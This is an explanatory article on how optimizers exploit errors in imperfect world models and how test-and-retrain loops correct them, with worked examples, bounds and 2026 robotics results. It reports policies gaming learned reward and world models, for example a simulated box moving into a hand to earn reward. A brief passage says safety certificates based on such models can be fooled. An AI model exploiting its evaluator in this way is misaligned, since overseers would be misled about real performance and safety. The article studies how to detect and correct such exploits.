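# Correcting model exploits by testing them and retraining the model

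## What is a model exploit, and how is one corrected?

A world model is a program that predicts the results of an action. Engineers write some world models by hand, such as the physics simulators used in robotics, and train others on recorded data. A second program, the optimizer, uses the model to search for a course of action that scores well. Model-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, relies on this approach because trials inside a model use few resources and break nothing. But every model is wrong somewhere, and a search for high scores tends to find actions whose scores the model overestimates.

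According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, researchers wrote about model exploits for years as "model bias" and "compounding error", and the term "model exploitation" became common only after 2018. A related problem in robotics is the sim-to-real gap, the drop in performance when a controller moves from a simulator to a physical machine. Economists know a similar problem from the Lucas critique of 1976, which is that a policy rule derived from an estimated model can fail once people adapt to the rule.

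One remedy is to try the suspicious plan, record the result and retrain the model on it. Whether this works, and how quickly, depends on details that we need some terms to explain.

### Three ways to drive to work

When a commuter follows a navigation app, the state is everything relevant about the present situation, such as the car's location and the time. At each junction, the driver's possible actions are to turn left, turn right or go straight on. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action (after a left turn at a given junction at 8.05, the car will most likely reach the roundabout at 8.09). Each step earns a reward, and the return is the total reward over the trip. If the driver starts with 60 points and loses one per minute, a 27-minute trip has a return of 33. A plan is a fixed list of actions, whereas a policy is a rule that gives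 an action for every state, so it also covers a road closure halfway through the trip.

Suppose there are three routes, with these invented figures:

| Route | Predicted return | Real return | Error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 27 | 30 | −3 |
| Ring road | 26 | 31 | −5 |
| Farm track | 33 | 25 | +8 |

The errors sum to zero, so the app has no general bias towards short travel times. The optimizer still picks the route with the highest prediction, 33, and the driver gets 25, the worst result of the three. A route can rank first because it is fast or because its prediction is inflated, and choosing the maximum does not distinguish between the two. Routes that the model underestimates rank lower, so nobody notices those errors.

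Decision analysts have studied the same effect. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value, without adjusting the estimates, should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their example of three options that are all truly worth zero, with independent estimates whose standard deviation is one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. With a thousand such options, it would be about 3.2.

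A planner inside a world model may consider far more candidates than that. The figure does not apply directly, because the candidates' errors are not independent. For example, two routes over the same bridge share any error about the bridge. But many planners also do not pick candidates at random. Some follow the model's gradients towards higher predicted reward, and the survey *World Models* (2026) describes these methods as highly efficient but more vulnerable to model errors.

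The farm track is a model exploit, meaning a plan or policy that the optimizer prefers because of an error in the model and that does worse in reality than the model predicts. If the app had predicted 33 for the ring road and the driver had got 31, the prediction would have been too high, but the ring road would not have been an exploit, because it was still the right road to take.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a stricter, purely ordinal definition. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under transition model $T$. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

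$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

The farm track and the ring road are such a pair, with the app's map as one transition model and the real roads as the other. The definition requires only that a reversal exists, whether or not an optimizer would ever find the offending policy. The paper proves that a reversal nearly always exists on large sets of policies.

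### The correction loop

The remedy runs in rounds.

1. Fit the model to all the data collected so far.
2. Search the model for the policy with the highest predicted return, and write the prediction down.
3. Run that policy and record every transition.
4. Compare the predicted return with the real one. A large shortfall points to an exploit.
5. Add the recorded transitions to the data, whatever the comparison showed.
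6. Refit the model and go back to step 2.

A patch is a change to the model meant to remove one discovered exploit. In this loop, the patch consists of refitting the model on data from the exploit.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, explains that fitting the model once and then planning is not enough, because the policy may lead into states for which nobody has collected data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. His generic algorithm therefore alternates between collecting data, updating the model and updating the policy. It omits step 4, the comparison, which lets the people running the loop judge whether they have an exploit and when they can stop. Comparing step by step also helps, because two errors can cancel in the total.

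*Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for a planner on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright. The two differed little over three random seeds with ten test episodes each, which is reassuring, but only for this task and this way of planning. According to the paper, the difference was probably small because the planner looked a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

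In the commuter example, the driver takes the farm track in the first round. The app predicted a return of 33, but the actual return is 25, so refitting the model lowers its prediction to 25. The main road now has the highest predicted return, 27. The driver takes it and gets 30, and the model's prediction rises to 30. This removes the exploit, but the loop settles on the second-best road. The ring road would return 31, but the model still predicts 26, so the driver never tries it.

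Murphy describes this resting point as the equilibrium of a two-player game. One player picks the policy with the best predicted return, the other picks the model that best fits the data from that policy, and at equilibrium neither can improve. A theorem he reports limits how far the equilibrium policy can fall short of the best one. The limit depends in part on how much the best policy's path in the model would differ from its path in reality, which is hard to check for a policy nobody has run. In the example, the equilibrium policy falls one point short of the best one.

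Regret puts a number on such losses. It is the return lost over all rounds compared with always having used the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$\text{Regret}_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big( J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_n) \big),$$

where $\pi_n$ is the policy of round $n$ and $J$ is the real return. The commuter loses 6 points on the first day and 1 on every day after that. Over 250 working days the regret is 255, and the exploit accounts for only 6 of it. If regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds, as here, the loop never stops paying for its mistakes. If it grows more slowly than that, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

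Refitting can also fail when the model class, the set of models that the learner can express, is misspecified, meaning that none of them matches reality. Suppose that the farm track takes 35 minutes after rain and 24 in dry weather, that half the days are wet, and that the app can store only one travel time per road. The best single estimate is 29.5 minutes, which gives a return of 30.5. That beats the main road's 30, so the app selects the farm track every day, including wet days, when the actual return is 25. The exploit recurs whenever it rains, and more data will not remove it, because the app cannot represent a travel time that depends on the weather. Murphy likewise promises convergence only if the model is powerful enough and the policy explores widely enough.

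### What to test, and against what

Running the whole plan is the most informative test, but it takes the most resources. It shows how errors accumulate over the plan and requires no hypothesis about where the model is wrong. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) took a policy that exploited a learned model and ran it on a real robot to collect data for correcting the model.

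Testing a single transition takes less effort. The commuter could drive as far as the start of the farm track and look at the surface. The tester has to know which transition to check, though, and usually chooses one where the model's uncertainty is high. *RENEW* (2026) directs its preference queries to the transitions with the highest uncertainty, although it repairs the model from stated preferences instead of new demonstrations. This kind of search would presumably miss errors where the model's uncertainty is low.

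A third option is to test the plan on a smaller scale, for example by riding a bicycle along the track before driving a loaded van on it. This limits the damage, but the result is informative only if the small case resembles the large one, and that is also a prediction that can be wrong.

The answer can come from reality or from a higher-fidelity simulator, which matches reality more closely but usually needs more computation. Testing in a simulator can be faster and doesn't break anything. But the better simulator is still a model, so a plan that exploits an error both simulators share will pass. Even simulators that researchers treat as ground truth have such errors. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* describes a cheetah-like simulated runner, trained with model-based reinforcement learning, whose "flashy" solution became a stock example of a program breaking its simulation.

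Sometimes no test is available. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed set of recorded data, so, as *World Models* notes, it cannot correct errors in its imagined trajectories by exploring further. According to *RENEW*, the typical response is pessimism, which means penalizing the policy for visiting states where the model is uncertain, or keeping it close to familiar behaviour. Another common precaution is to let the model predict only a few steps at a time, so that errors have less time to accumulate. These methods steer the optimizer away from the model's errors without correcting them. A pessimistic app might add ten minutes to every road that nobody has driven, which would make it avoid a genuine shortcut as well as the farm track.

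### How far a small error can carry

A test reveals the error in a predicted return after the fact, but the simulation lemma puts an upper limit on that error in advance, based on the accuracy of the model's one-step predictions. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, credit the lemma to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh.

The lemma discounts the future. It multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a discount of 0.99 gives a scale from 0 to 100. To measure the model's error at one state and action, take the predicted and the real probability of each possible next state and add up the absolute differences. This sum is the L1 error. A value of 0.01 means that the model puts 0.005 of the probability,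 half a percentage point, on the wrong next states; the sum counts it twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. If the L1 error is at most $\epsilon_T$ everywhere, and the error in predicted reward at most $\epsilon_R$, then for every policy

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V$ is the real expected return and $\hat V$ the predicted one. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma with the same constants.

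Suppose the rewards are known exactly, the discount is 0.99, and the L1 error is 0.01 everywhere. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5, on a scale of 100 points. On a single step, the misplaced 0.005 of probability can change the return by at most 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 points, or 0.495 after one step's discount. The same can happen on every later step, and at this discount all the steps together weigh as much as 100 undiscounted ones, which gives 49.5. So even if a model places 99.5% of the probability correctly at every step, its estimate of a policy's return may be off by almost half the scale.

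That argument overcounts. It lets the model misplace a fresh 0.005 at each step even of probability that has already gone astray, so that in the end more than all of it is in the wrong place. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the predicted and real distributions, which after $t$ steps is still at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. Their bound is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

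which comes to 33.1 in the example. The table applies both bounds to an L1 error of 0.01 with exact rewards.

| Discount | Highest possible return | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

In the last row, the original lemma's bound on the error is five times the largest possible return, so it rules out nothing. The tighter bound still rules out some errors, but the conclusion about long horizons is much the same.

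Lobel and Parr's bound cannot be tightened without extra assumptions, because they construct a case that reaches it exactly. Swapping the model and reality in that case makes the model too optimistic, which gives a simple example of an exploit. In the model, one state gives 1 point per step forever. In reality, each step also has a 0.5% chance of leading permanently to a state that gives nothing. The model predicts a value of 100, but the true value is 66.9.

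Most models will do better than the worst case because their errors partly cancel. But an optimizer selects policies for which the model's errors add up in the policy's favour, so the worst case matters more here than it would for a policy chosen without using the model.

The lemma concerns the difference between two evaluations of one policy. The loss from using the policy the model rates highest instead of the best one can be twice as large, because the model may overestimate the first and underestimate the second. Lobel and Parr's derivation splits this loss into parts that can be calculated exactly for the commuter. The app underestimated the ring road by 5 and overestimated the farm track by 8, a total error of 13. Subtracting the lead of 7 that it predicted for the farm track leaves the driver's loss of 6.

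To guarantee a predicted return to within one point in 100 at a discount of 0.99, a model must have an L1 error of at most about 0.0002 for every state and action. Few learned models could be that accurate, especially in states missing from their data. The correction loop instead tests the model in the states that the optimizer's policies actually reach and leaves errors elsewhere uncorrected.

### Finding a policy and certifying one

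So far the model has been used to find a good policy, and an exploit makes that policy perform worse. The driver arrives six minutes later than necessary, and the record of the trip improves the model. For this use, the model only has to rank the routes correctly. If it overestimates every route by the same ten minutes, the driver still picks the fastest one.

People can also use a model to certify that a plan stays within a stated safety limit before they act on it. Guaranteed-safe AI proposals depend on this use, because they allow an AI system to act only on plans with a safety proof relative to a world model. An exploit in this setting is a plan that the model certifies as safe even though it breaks the limit. A model that ranks plans correctly can still make this error, since even the best available plan may break the limit.

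Suppose that a model has an L1 error of 0.01 everywhere and gives a plan zero probability of an irreversible crash within 100 steps. By Lobel and Parr's overlap argument, the real probability can be as high as 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. The L1 error would have to be below 0.00000002 to lower that maximum to one in a million. An optimizer that searches among the plans that pass the check will favour those that pass because of an error, just as it favoured the farm track.

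Testing is also harder here. The farm track was discovered on the first trip, but a plan that fails once in a thousand runs will probably pass a hundred trials. When a test does expose the false certificate, it does so by causing the crash that the certificate was supposed to rule out.

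## Does the correction loop work on today's learned world models?

The commuter's app stored one number per road, so correcting it meant replacing that number. The world models that robotics researchers now train are neural networks, some with billions of parameters, and they have no single entry to replace. Many of them take recent camera images and a proposed action and generate video of what should happen next. To correct an error, researchers fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training on a mixture of old and new recordings, and then test whether the error is gone.

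Several groups published results from correction loops in 2026, and the policies they trained usually improved. But repaired models are also trained on more data, and few of the experiments separate the two effects, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from correcting exploits.

### A box that moves by itself

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a dexterous hand, collected the correction data. Its task was to grasp a box by a flexible handle and lift it above a table. The researchers trained the policy from scratch inside a video model with 1.4 billion parameters, which had learned from 16.5 hours of "play", recordings of varied movements with no fixed task. A separate reward model evaluated whether each generated image looked like part of a demonstration of the task. The policy could therefore earn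 reward for an image that looked right, regardless of how the box had got there.

The policy found two ways to do this. In one, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped from the table into the hand. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance while the box slid towards it, as if an "invisible force" were pulling it. Perhaps a hand in a lifting pose usually held a box in the recordings, so the model learned to expect the two together without learning that the hand must first close on the handle.

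In each of seven rounds, the team ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and fine-tuned the model. Each round yielded between 0.19 and 1 hour of recordings, for a total of 4.4 hours, about a fifth of the final dataset. Each time, the researchers started from the model trained on play data and fine-tuned it on that data plus all the recordings collected since, so the recordings that exposed early exploits stayed in the training set. They also replaced the reward model each round, because a policy can exploit errors in the reward as well as in the predicted motion.

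The final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 trials on the real robot, but it is unclear how much patching contributed. The paper's evidence on patching is a set of image sequences in which the box teleports or drifts in the original model but not in the patched one. This shows that the model unlearned two known exploits. The paper does not report a success rate for a policy trained in the unpatched model. That rate was probably low, since a robot that waits for the box to come to it would not lift it. A more useful comparison would be with a model given another 4.4 hours of ordinary play data, but the paper does not report that either.

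Other results from the same task also make the 8 out of 10 harder to interpret. A policy trained without a world model, by imitating 231 demonstrations, succeeded 7 times, and ten trials are too few to show that the two policies differ. A policy trained in the same world model with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded only once, so the patched model did not guarantee a good policy.

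The team also looked for errors by hand. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset explored the world model, noted where its predictions were wrong, and then collected real data for those situations. This method should find different errors than an optimizer does, because a person notices scenes that look wrong, while an optimizer finds errors that raise the reward. The paper does not compare the two methods.

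The paper does give one reason to run exploits instead of relying on the model's own uncertainty. Besides the large video model, the researchers used a smaller model to compute gradients. They tested both on 64 recordings that neither was trained on, and compared how widely each model's predictions varied with how wrong they were. The ratio of spread to error was 0.665 for the large model and 0.275 for the small one, which the paper calls "confidently wrong". Checking only the transitions that the small model marked as uncertain would therefore have missed many of its errors. Policies trained in the small model alone failed every real trial on all three of the paper's tasks.

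### Success rates before and after a repair

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) reports the success rates that the humanoid experiment lacks, although only in simulation. A physics simulator stands in for reality, and a simulated robot arm has to pick up a cube and put it down at a goal. The planner is a small neural network that improves a sequence of actions by following gradients through a learned world model. When the researchers inspected failed attempts, they found that the planner was exploiting the model. The gripper missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube had attached to the arm.

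Each round of correction involved running the trained planners for 3,600 episodes, mixing the results half and half with the original expert data, fine-tuning the world model and retraining the planner. The success rate rose from 85.3% to 93.3% with the world model PLDM, cutting failures by more than half, and from 92.7% to 95.0% with the world model LeWM.

The paper's main score makes the gain look larger, rising from 66.6 to 84.8 for PLDM, but it is not a success rate. An arm that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time at this distance from the goal, so Sommer and Schilling reasonably rescale the results to make 56% count as zero.

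They ran two rounds and reported whichever did better on a separate set of validation tasks. For LeWM, the validation score was 93.00% after one round and 92.75% after two, so the second round did not help. For PLDM, it was 83.25% after one round and 90.33% after two. PLDM's score after one round was lower than the 85.3% that the unrepaired planner scored on the final test. The two sets of tasks differ, so this does not prove that the first round did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Someone who stopped after one round might have concluded that the loop does not work.

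Would another 3,600 episodes of expert data have done just as well? Sommer and Schilling did not run that comparison.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the loop on a real robot arm. Their policy was a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The five kinds of task were stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping marks off a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. These involve frequent contact or soft materials, which are hard to simulate.

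In each of two rounds, the arm attempted every kind of task 50 times, for 500 real runs in all. The researchers fine-tuned the world model on these runs, including the failures, then ran the policy inside it to produce 500 imagined runs per task. A reward model picked out the imagined runs that seemed to succeed, and the policy learned to imitate them together with the real successes. For comparison, another policy had the same number of real runs but learned only from its real successes.

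| Success rate on the real arm | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes only | 46.0% | 64.8% | 75.2% |
| Real and imagined successes | 46.0% | 74.4% | 86.8% |

Most of the improvement came without a world model. The imagined runs added 9.6 percentage points after the first round and 11.6 after the second. With 50 trials per task, or 250 in total, the final difference is unlikely to be chance, so using an updated world model helped. The experiment doesn't show whether the updates themselves mattered, because it didn't include a policy trained in a frozen world model.

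There is indirect evidence that it did. Guo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded clips involving physical contact in two versions of the world model, one fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations and the other also on the policy's own runs. The real robot had failed in 20 of the clips. The expert-only version predicted success in 11 of those 20, and the updated version in only 1. The updated version recognized slightly fewer of the 30 real successes, 26 instead of 28. That is a good trade for this method, because wrongly predicting failure only loses the policy one usable example, while wrongly predicting success teaches it to imitate a movement that fails.

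The reward model had a similar bias, which correcting only the predicted motion would not have fixed. When prompted to judge whether a clip showed a success, it output "yes" for 8 of 18 failures. The researchers therefore accepted a run only if the reward model gave "yes" a probability above 80%, which greatly reduced the false positives.

### More data, or data from the right policy?

A policy can improve after training on imagined runs even if the world model is wrong about what actions do. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* that the generated images may simply make the policy better at handling visual variety. A higher success rate is therefore weak evidence that a repair to the world model worked.

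To test the models themselves, they had each one predict how the robot's hands would move under a list of commands, then compared the predictions with a simulator that executed the same commands. Some commands came from expert demonstrations. Others were slightly altered, taken from a different starting situation, produced by a learned policy, or drawn from everything the robot could feasibly do. All six models trained only on expert data did worse on the unfamiliar commands. Their average error rose by 0.022 to 0.048 metres, on a measure that also penalizes broken images. Some failures looked plausible on video, with an intact robot making the wrong movement.

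Training on a broader range of commands reduced these errors without anyone first finding an exploit. The error on the whole test fell from 0.0379 to 0.0293 for Ctrl-World, the model that Guo and colleagues also started from, and from 0.0708 to 0.0371 for another model, Motus. So more varied data alone may achieve part of what a correction loop achieves.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of this question. It compared world models trained on the same amount of data from different policies. A simulator again took the place of the real world. The starting policy had learned from one demonstration per task. The researchers ran it 1,500 times, trained a video model on those runs and improved the policy inside that model by reinforcement learning. They then ran the improved policy 1,000 times, fine-tuned the model once on the new runs and continued training the policy.

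For comparison, they trained policies in models trained only on runs of the starting policy, either 1,500 or 2,500 of them. The table gives the resulting policies' success rates on two sets of ten tasks, Spatial and Object.

| Data for the world model | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 runs of the starting policy | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| 2,500 runs of the starting policy | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
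| 1,500 runs of the starting policy and 1,000 of the improved policy | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

The starting policy averaged 50.0%, so most of the gain came from training in a frozen model. Another 1,000 runs of the starting policy added only 1.7 points, while 1,000 runs of the improved policy added 6.7. The 5-point difference is the benefit of collecting data with the policy that the optimizer has just produced, as the theory of on-policy data predicts.

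This is good evidence, but it comes from one paper and one update, and the results have no error bars. It also does not show that targeting exploits helps. Jiang and colleagues recorded ordinary runs of the improved policy, whether or not it was exploiting anything. Those runs would include exploits, but also new successes and situations that the starting policy never reached. None of these experiments isolated the effect of targeting exploits. That would require comparing retraining on 1,000 runs chosen for a large gap between predicted and real return with retraining on 1,000 runs of the same policy chosen at random.

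Jiang and colleagues also try to avoid model errors by starting some imagined runs shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail, so that the model has fewer steps to drift from reality. Without this measure, the average success rate falls by 2.8 points, from 82.5% to 79.7%. Replacing the improved policy's runs with the same number of runs from the starting policy lowers it by 5.0 points. Avoiding errors and correcting them seem to complement each other.

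The same paper shows why an imperfect world model can be worth using. Across four sets of tasks, reinforcement learning applied directly to 2,500 runs in the simulator raised the success rate from 40.5% to only 44.6%. When the same number of runs was used to build and update a world model, the success rate reached 69.5%. The full method also raised success from 51.1% to 80.0% on one real robot arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on another, which has less precise motors and sensors. These real-world tests compare complete methods, so they don't isolate the effect of updating the world model.

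### Repairing a hand-written physics engine

Much of robotics still depends on hand-written simulators, known as physics engines. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rollback* that learned models have an advantage over these engines because they can learn from any new recording. Measurements from a real robot can tune an engine's parameters but cannot change the form of its equations. An engine with the wrong equations is misspecified, like the app that could store only one travel time per road.

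Engineers can get around this by attaching a learned component to the engine. He, Gao, Xiao and colleagues did so in *ASAP* (2025). They trained policies in a simulator to copy agile human movements, ran them on a real Unitree G1 robot and recorded its motion. Given the same commands, the simulated robot moved differently. The researchers then trained a network to adjust the commands sent to the simulator so that the simulated motion better matched the recording. They trained the policies further with this network attached, then removed it and ran the policies on the robot, which followed the intended movements more accurately than before. For the real-robot tests, they trained the network to correct only the ankles, where a mechanical linkage makes the simulator especially inaccurate.

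This version of the loop keeps whatever the engine already gets right, so it can work with fewer recordings than a video model needs. But the added network is also a learned model, trained on only a limited set of movements, and a policy that moves differently could exploit its errors too.

### Searching again after the repair

Patching one exploit proves little if the optimizer would soon find another. In all the loops with learned models, the researchers trained the policy further after updating the model, so the optimizer could have found new exploits. The loops differed in how hard it searched.

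Guo and colleagues' policy imitates successful runs that it produced by chance, and never follows the model's gradients towards a higher score. Such a policy will rarely find a strange exploit, so its improvement over two rounds is weak evidence of how the same world model would hold up against a stronger optimizer. Sommer and Schilling's planner is a harder test because it does follow gradients.

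The tree search in Luo and colleagues' system may be harder still. It relies on the world model's ability to return exactly to an earlier moment, which a real robot can't do. The search starts from recorded real attempts, goes back to a decision, tries other actions and concentrates on the branches that succeed more often in the model. If the model wrongly predicts success on a branch, the search will explore that branch more. Luo and colleagues therefore correct the model continuously instead of in separate rounds. The robot, the search, the policy's training and the model's fine-tuning all run at the same time and share their data. They argue that a frozen simulator is adequate for evaluating a policy but not for training one, because an improving policy moves into the states that the simulator has seen least.

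They tested this on extracting a block, tossing a ball and a tabletop version of curling. Success rates were 10.67, 11.11 and 11.85 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing method. Within 8 hours of training on one robot, the policy beat the average human player at tossing and curling, although the demonstrations it started from were far below human level. The system combines a new way of searching with continuous correction, so it is unclear from these gains how much the correction contributed.

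Jiang and colleagues tracked the gap between success in the model and success in the environment. Before the update, imagined success kept rising while actual success lagged behind, as one would expect if the policy were learning to exploit the model. After the update, the gap narrowed. They made only one update, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap would have widened again with more training.

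The humanoid experiment ran for longer, and in the seventh round the team was still collecting data from policies that exploited the model. This suggests that the patched models still had exploits, though the paper does not list what each round found. Sommer and Schilling say that fine-tuning reduces the exploitation of model errors but does not eliminate it, and that "characterizing when it recurs remains open".

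## Why must the data come from the optimizer's own behaviour?

Jiang and colleagues' world model improved more with 1,000 runs of the latest policy than with another 1,000 runs of the starting policy. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason for such a difference. They compare fitting a model once, on data collected beforehand, with refitting it in rounds on data that come partly from the latest policy. "Agnostic" means their guarantees hold even if no model in the chosen class matches the true system exactly.

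### Fitting once and then optimizing

In the batch method, an engineer collects all the data at the start, fits a model and then searches for the policy that performs best in that model. The data come from an exploration distribution, which fixes how often to try each action in each state. The engineer might record an expert, run an existing controller with some random variation, or try every action in every state equally often.

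The guarantee for this method builds on the simulation lemma. Instead of limiting the model's L1 error everywhere, Ross and Bagnell average it over the states and actions that a policy reaches in reality. Call this average $e(\pi)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predicted and real returns of $\pi$ differ by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}H\,e(\pi)$, where $H = \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. Applying this to both the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and some comparison policy $\pi'$ gives

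$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi') - \epsilon_{\text{plan}} - \tfrac{1}{2}H\big(e(\hat\pi) + e(\pi')\big).$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the amount by which $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi'$ inside the model. It is at most zero if the optimizer finds the model's best policy.

The exploration data reveal neither $e(\hat\pi)$ nor $e(\pi')$, only the model's average error $\epsilon$ on the data themselves. The mismatch factor $c(\pi)$ connects them. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between the share of its time that $\pi$ spends there and the share of the data collected there. Since $e(\pi)$ is at most $c(\pi)\,\epsilon$,

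$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi') - \epsilon_{\text{plan}} - \frac{c(\hat\pi) + c(\pi')}{2}\,H\,\epsilon.$$

Suppose the learned policy spends 50% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the data. The policy's mismatch factor is then 0.5/0.001 = 500. If the model misplaces half the probability in that situation (an L1 error of 1) and is perfect everywhere else, its average error is only 0.001 on the data but 0.5 where the policy goes. At a discount of 0.9, the bound allows a loss of about 22.5 points, even if the comparison policy's factor is only 1. The return cannot exceed 10 points, so the bound rules out no possible loss.

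Ross and Bagnell expect such cases in practice, because the optimizer tends to choose policies that go where the model overestimates the reward for lack of data. Nobody knows in advance which policy it will choose, so the batch method needs data that cover all of them. Trying every state and action equally often limits the mismatch factor to the number of state-action pairs, which is still 10,000 with 1,000 states and 10 actions. Chen and colleagues found that varied data help, but in a large world variety alone leaves very little data for each state and action.

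### Half the data from the current policy

The alternative adapts an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced it for policies that imitate an expert, such as a policy that steers a car in a racing game. Such a policy can make a small mistake and end up in a state that the expert never visited. Ross and Bagnell's version for world models follows the correction loop and keeps the data from all earlier rounds, but only half of each round's new transitions come from running the current policy in reality. The other half come from the exploration distribution. It also differs in using a no-regret learner to update the model.

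A no-regret learner's average prediction loss, over many rounds, approaches that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Regret here means excess prediction loss, not lost return. Refitting the model to all the data so far, with suitable regularization, is no-regret if the fitting problem is convex, which roughly means that it has no false minima where the search could get stuck. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem does not directly cover the video models that robotics researchers now use.

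The learned policy's mismatch factor disappears because half of each round's data comes from that policy. If $e_\nu$ is the model's error on the exploration half, its average error on round $n$'s data is $\tfrac{1}{2}e(\pi_n) + \tfrac{1}{2}e_\nu$. The policy's own error is now part of the training error, so nobody has to infer it from data collected elsewhere. The comparison policy still depends on the exploration half, through $e(\pi') \le c(\pi')\,e_\nu$. As a mismatch factor is never below 1, the sum $e(\pi_n) + e(\pi')$ is at most $2c(\pi')$ times the round's average error. Averaging over all rounds gives the theorem:

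$$J(\bar\pi) \ge J(\pi') - \epsilon_{\text{plan}} - c(\pi')\,H\,(\epsilon_{\text{model}} + \epsilon_{\text{regret}}).$$

The mixture policy $\bar\pi$ picks one round's policy at random before each run and follows it throughout, and $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is now an average over rounds. $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the lowest average error that any model in the class achieves on the combined data. $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ is the amount by which the learner's average error exceeds that minimum, and it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ rounds.

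In the example, the faulty model's average error on a round's data would be 0.25 instead of 0.001. The policy could still lose as much in that round, because the model is as wrong as before, but the error appears in the training data, so the next refit can reduce it. Once the average error on each round's new data falls to 0.001, the bound limits the loss to 0.09 points, whereas the batch method could lose 22.5 points with the same average error.

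Recorded transitions do not reveal the L1 error, because each shows a single outcome and not the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Learners usually maximize the likelihood of the recorded outcomes instead, which minimizes another measure of error, the KL divergence. The L1 error is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence, so cutting the divergence by a factor of 100 improves the guarantee only tenfold.

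### Why the policy's own data are not enough

The comparison policy's factor remains because no learner can be sure of matching a policy whose states are missing from its data. The commuter who never drives the ring road has no data on it, so the mismatch factor is infinite. If half the trips were chosen from a list of all three roads, the app would soon record the ring road's real return of 31 and recommend it. The theorem covers only the return of the policies, so it leaves out any return lost on those extra trips.

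Abbeel and Ng (2005) proved in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop doesn't need continued exploration if it begins with a teacher's demonstrations. They wanted to avoid algorithms that deliberately seek out poorly modelled states, because such algorithms may crash a helicopter. Their helicopter project had its first crash when a human pilot, exploring the limits of flight, moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. After the demonstrations, their loop runs only policies chosen to do the task as well as the current model allows. It stops when one of them does about as well as the teacher.

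Their proof shows why the failures must end. The demonstrations make the model accurate for the teacher's policy. The optimizer could have chosen that policy, so the policy it chooses must have at least as high a predicted return. If the chosen policy does clearly worse than the teacher in reality, the model must have overestimated its return. By the simulation lemma, the policy must be visiting states that the model predicts badly, and running it collects data about them. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate everywhere.

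The number of demonstrations and rounds needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the formulas give enormous figures. For ten states, two actions, 100 steps, a permitted shortfall of 10 points out of about 100 and a 5% chance of failure, the proof shows that nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ demonstrations are sufficient. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) notes that the number of demonstrations grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error, and the number of interactions with its inverse fifth power. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the demonstrations by 8 and the interactions by 32. The proof is more useful for explaining why the loop works than for planning how much data to collect.

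It also assumes that some model in the class matches reality, and the class must be either a finite table of probabilities or a linear function of known features. If no model in the class matches reality, improving the fit in one place can worsen it in another. After 50 rounds of equal size, demonstrations from the first round make up only 2% of the data, and the best-fitting model may predict them poorly in order to predict the other 98% better. The model could then underestimate the value of the teacher's policy, and the optimizer would no longer choose that policy. For this reason, Ross and Bagnell consider the even balance between the two kinds of data crucial.

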